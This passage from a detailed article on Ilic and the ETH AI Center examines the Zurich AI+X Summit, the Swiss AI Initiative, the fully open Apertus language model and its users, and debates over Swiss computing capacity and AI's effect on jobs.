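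The summit already had more than 2,000 attendees in 2022, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Where AI masters meet economy* (2022), and attendance has hardly grown since, at least in round numbers. The organizers have instead added a week of other events around it. The ETH AI Center and Greater Zurich Area started the Zurich AI Festival in 2025, with support from the city, the canton and the tourist office. The first festival had 26 events at 17 locations and attracted more than 6,500 participants from 78 countries, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Zurich AI Festival 2026*. That total probably includes the summit's 2,000, and it may count people twice if they went to several events. Greater Zurich Area, whose job is to attract companies to the region, expected about 7,000 in 2026.

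The sixth summit took place on 1 October 2026, and robots were again prominent. One robot arm poured water and alcohol-free beer, according to Netzwoche's *Wie Menschen KI formen und KI die Gesellschaft prägt* (2026). On a panel about AI in robotics, Jorge Pena Queralta of ZHAW said that people can now teach robots almost anything and that the challenge is to make them safe and reliable.

A delegation from Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton, came to promote its own AI research and companies. According to Corriere del Ticino's *Dal Ticino a Zurigo, ecco i pionieri dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the delegation presented two local uses of AI. A company and the cantonal IT office had built a system to translate confidential documents, and researchers were working with the canton's hospitals on automatic discharge letters. The newspaper described the summit as a step toward the international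 AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027.

Ilic later told Netzwoche that Zurich had a very strong AI community and that the organizers had tried to fit business, industry and research into one week. He said it was important to them to make the AI ecosystem personal by bringing together professors, students, entrepreneurs, researchers and the public sector. The magazine called him the center's head and founder, so he was evidently still running it in October 2026. Greater Zurich Area had described him as "co-founder and managing director" as early as 2022.

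His remarks were close to what he had told SwissCore in 2020 about motivated people meeting over coffee. In 2022 he had stated a more ambitious goal, to make Switzerland one of the best places in the world for AI. By the usual signs of a good location, such as research, events and offices of foreign companies, Zurich had made much progress by 2026. But big employers benefit from this as well as founders, and the festival's program that year offered visits to Google's research labs.

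## Ilic's aims for trustworthy and useful AI, and what followed

Since 2020, the center's stated aim has been AI that is trustworthy, accessible and inclusive. Soon after the opening, Ilic told Swissinfo that trustworthy and inclusive AI means involving different groups of the population equally and respecting individual rights. AI is accessible, he said, if small and medium-sized firms can use it as well as large companies.

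Accessibility is the easiest of these aims to check, since one can look for small firms that use the center's work. Ilic gave trustworthiness and inclusion a single definition, so it is unclear what makes a system trustworthy beyond treating people fairly. He asked how anyone could judge whether an algorithm is fair, noted that scores of guidelines already existed, and wanted the center to take its own position.

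ETH Zurich's opening announcement was more technical. Models had to work reliably, and their results had to be robust (holding up when conditions change), explainable and fair. Krause stressed reliability and interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its result). Researchers can test for most of these properties, but someone could still use a model that passed every test to violate people's rights, which was Ilic's concern. He later adopted some of the technical vocabulary. Probably in 2021, he told Greater Zurich Area that "we need fair, explainable AI systems" and that people expect the same quality and stability from AI as from Swiss products.

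### Values and responsibility

Swissinfo asked Ilic whether the center would address who should get access to military applications of AI, and whether it would advise companies on such questions. He replied that technology is not simply neutral and that the person who designs something new carries a certain responsibility. He wanted European values to influence AI, partly by training people who would take those values into later jobs. His answer was reasonable but general, and he did not say whether the center would turn down a military project.

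He told SwissCore more bluntly that technological progress was inevitable, and that if Europe did not shape AI according to its values, "then we have to accept what's happening". He also thought Switzerland was sometimes too hesitant about new technology.

A third option is to regulate what others build, as the European Union has done with its AI Act. Switzerland has decided against a similar general law and plans to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention instead, according to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, an outlook for 2026. Ilic's argument still partly holds, because a regulator can ban a harmful product but can't easily make a foreign company build one that suits a small country.

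The center was one of six initiators of AI House Davos, a venue for talks on AI during the World Economic Forum. By January 2024, Ilic's wording had changed slightly. In Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos*, he said that AI should be "accessible, trustworthy, and safe for everybody", but did not explain what he meant by "safe".

Many AI researchers use that word to mean keeping very capable systems under human control, or preventing catastrophes. Ilic did not mention either in his Davos statement, the two 2020 interviews, or his later remarks to Swissinfo about computing power and language models. He may have discussed them elsewhere, so his silence on these occasions is not evidence of his views.

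### What the center did about trust

Ilic's main example of ethical oversight was the ethics professor on the center's steering committee. He did not name the professor or describe a project that the professor had changed or stopped. One member can have influence by asking awkward questions early, but Ilic's account does not show whether this happened.

The national Swiss AI Initiative has its own steering committee, and none of the six voting members named in the initiative's *Organization* is an ethicist. The initiative did get legal advice for its main language model, Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, lists two advisers from Vischer, a Swiss law firm.

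Work on reliability is better documented. The center worked with the Swiss federal railways, Siemens Mobility and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow to study AI for maintaining railway tracks and trains, where mistakes can be dangerous. "Trustworthy AI systems" also became a suggested topic for fellows. Alizée Pace, the first doctoral fellow to graduate, worked on reinforcement learning from existing records and people's stated preferences. This matters in places such as hospitals, where a program can't safely learn by trial and error.

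When Pace graduated in February 2025, the ETH AI Center announced that she would join Google DeepMind in Zurich. Her move is probably partly a success for Ilic's plan, since she is taking her training outside the university, and partly the loss of talent that Krause worries about.

Ilic had also promised events for the public. In April 2025 the center held a session called "AI at the Service of Humankind", where Krause joined a panel with Paolo Benanti of the Vatican and Mario Rasetti, an emeritus professor from Turin. That autumn it was a partner in the Swiss {ai} Weeks, five weeks of events for experts, companies and the public, according to Panter, who co-initiated them. ETH Zurich's *Global Lecture Series* (2026) lists a conversation about advanced AI models on 10 December 2026 with Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, and Ana Klimovic, one of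 ETH's voting members on the initiative's committee. It is unknown whether any of these events made people trust AI more, or whether they mostly attracted people who were already interested.

### The Swiss AI Initiative

The center's largest effort to make AI accessible is the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH and EPFL launched in December 2023. The two universities wanted to share their models, software and expertise with society and industry as openly and directly as possible, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. They expected small firms and public services to benefit directly.

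The Swiss AI Initiative started with more than 10 million GPU hours on Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, and later received CHF 20 million from the ETH Board for 2025 to 2028. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, and Alps has over 10,000 such chips, so 10 million hours is about six weeks of running the whole machine. By July 2025 the researchers had access to more than 20 million hours a year, according to AIhub.

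ETH and EPFL then founded the SNAI to run the initiative. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* names Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, executive director of the EPFL AI Center, as the institute's executive co-directors. The two universities staff its supervisory, management and research bodies equally.

Ilic has a managerial role in the initiative. The ETH AI Center and EPFL AI Center once listed him as "coordination lead", and he now sits on the executive committee with Martin Rajman of EPFL. The professors on the steering committee set the strategy and decide who gets resources. Research groups can apply for these resources through regular calls, and the third call for large projects closed in March 2026.

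### Apertus

The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a language model that ETH, EPFL and CSCS released on 2 September 2025. The name is Latin for "open". According to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, the model is "fully open", which means the team published its architecture, training data and training recipes as well as its weights. Many developers of "open" models publish only the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned.

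Outsiders can therefore check what went into the model. In principle they could also rebuild it, but few could afford to. According to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and the electricity alone cost over CHF 1 million.

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for the weights). The researchers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in about 1,800 languages. About 40 percent of the data, or about six trillion tokens, was not in English. This is the center's most concrete contribution to inclusion, though the coverage must be very uneven, because widely spoken languages will have supplied most of the non-English text.

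The team also tried to respect people's rights over their data:

- It used only publicly available text.
- It removed the pages of websites that had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text had been collected.
- It filtered out personal data before training.
- It used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of what the model learns to predict, so that the model is much less likely to repeat a text word for word.

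*Apertus* (2026), the conference version of the technical report, puts the model close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and level with or ahead of comparable models for which only the weights are public. Leandro von Werra, head of research at the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, told Swissinfo at the launch that it was "not totally unique, but it's still a trailblazer" because of its scale.

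Apertus is still not close to the best commercial models. Imanol Schlag, one of the three project leads, said in the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* that the purpose was to give organizations a transparent model they could build on with confidence, not to compete with those models.

The new version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026. It can process images and audio as well as text, and it reasons and follows instructions better. The team continued training the existing models, the small one on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion. According to the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the new models can handle up to 262,144 tokens at once and perform about as well as others of their size.

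One day after the release, the Swiss digital agency Liip put the new version of Apertus into an open-source edition of ZueriCityGPT, its chatbot about the city of Zurich. At about the same time, it upgraded the main edition to one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Liip is only one company, but its use of an American model for its main service suggests that the Apertus project still has far to go.

### Who uses it

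Since 17 September 2026, users of Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss privacy company Proton, have been able to choose Apertus 1.5. They can also send anonymized feedback on its answers (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). Commercial developers learn a great deal from such feedback, but the Apertus researchers had never had any from real-world use. Proton has tens of millions of users, though it is unknown how many choose Apertus.

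Other users fit Ilic's idea of access more closely. At the AI+X Summit, the canton of Ticino's delegation presented the canton's translation service, which runs on Apertus, so confidential documents don't have to go to a commercial provider. Bajour, a local news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to prepare political news for its newsletter and is sharing its tools with other newsrooms.

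Apertus had passed one million downloads by the end of 2025. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one person can download a model many times and never run it. Hardware is also a barrier for small firms. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the large model takes up about 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer can load, and the small one about 16. The team has since released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker machines, and Public AI offers the large model as an online chatbot (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

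The center and its partners have made AI more available to small organizations, which is much of what Ilic promised in 2020. It is less clear that many small firms have used it. Thilo Stadelmann, an AI professor at ZHAW, expects most of the economic benefit to come from hundreds of little-known projects between such firms and research institutes, not from flagship projects like Apertus.

Openness is also hard to reconcile with Ilic's view that designers are responsible for what they make. Apertus has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows research and commercial use, and its designers have little control over a copy once someone has downloaded it. The best defense of this openness is probably that outsiders can inspect the model for faults, and that anyone with bad intentions can find a more capable model elsewhere.

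### Who gets the credit

Hernández-Cano and colleagues name Schlag and two EPFL professors, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi, as the leads of Apertus. Ilic is one of 12 advisers, whom they list alphabetically by first name.

On the day of the release, the center credited Ilic, M. Gabriel, D. Naeff, D. Dobos, Klimovic and Krause with "pivotal contributions". It also congratulated Schlag's team, including Eduard Ďurech and the fellows Ido Hakimi and Barna Pásztor. All three were in the core team that built the model. More than 100 scientists worked on Apertus, according to SATW.

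The center did not specify Ilic's contribution. Given his roles, he probably helped with organization, money and partners. A project of this size needs that work, but it would be wrong to call Apertus his model.

### The argument over computing power

By late 2025 Ilic was talking less about principles and more about resources. In Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, he said that Switzerland would have to spend more on AI and probably need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. Soon afterwards he said he wanted "an entire ecosystem around Apertus". Journalists were by then asking about sovereignty, not ethics, so the shift may partly reflect their questions rather than a change in his priorities.

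His estimate is less extreme than it sounds, since it works out at growth of about 35 to 58 percent a year, and better chips would supply part of that. Money is a bigger problem. Switzerland spent around CHF 100 million on Alps and is spending CHF 20 million on the initiative, while Singapore has set aside about CHF 1.3 billion for AI projects. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, agreed that Switzerland needed much bigger investments and complained that the government was cutting research budgets instead.

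Others see the problem differently. Thomas Schulthess, the head of CSCS, wants to move computing capacity abroad and use local resources for innovative pilot projects, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*. He thinks Switzerland will never run data centers as large as those of the leading technology companies. In ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026), Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council, calls the country's AI infrastructure too fragmented.

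These views are compatible with Ilic's estimate, which was about how much computing power the country needs, not where to put it. But they weaken the idea that Switzerland can shape AI independently. Even Apertus depended on American chips, which Switzerland was lucky to have bought before the US restricted exports, according to SATW. Salathé considers control of the whole supply chain "completely impossible" for a small country.

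### Does AI replace people?

In 2020 Ilic told Swissinfo that the center wanted to show that AI "supports people, it does not replace them". He had just been talking about medicine, where this fits what his colleagues are trying to do. Lausanne University Hospital planned to start testing Meditron, a medical language model meant to help staff make clinical decisions, in its emergency room in May 2026. More than 300 health professionals had already evaluated it on hypothetical cases.

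Ilic's sentence is harder to defend as a general claim about AI, because he treats support and replacement as opposites. If a tool helps each employee do twice as much, the employer can take on more work or manage with fewer people. Bajour's journalists use Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. This would otherwise take days, so the tool probably lets them do stories they would have skipped. Ticino's translation service may handle documents that nobody had time to translate, or it may do work that the canton would otherwise have paid translators to do.
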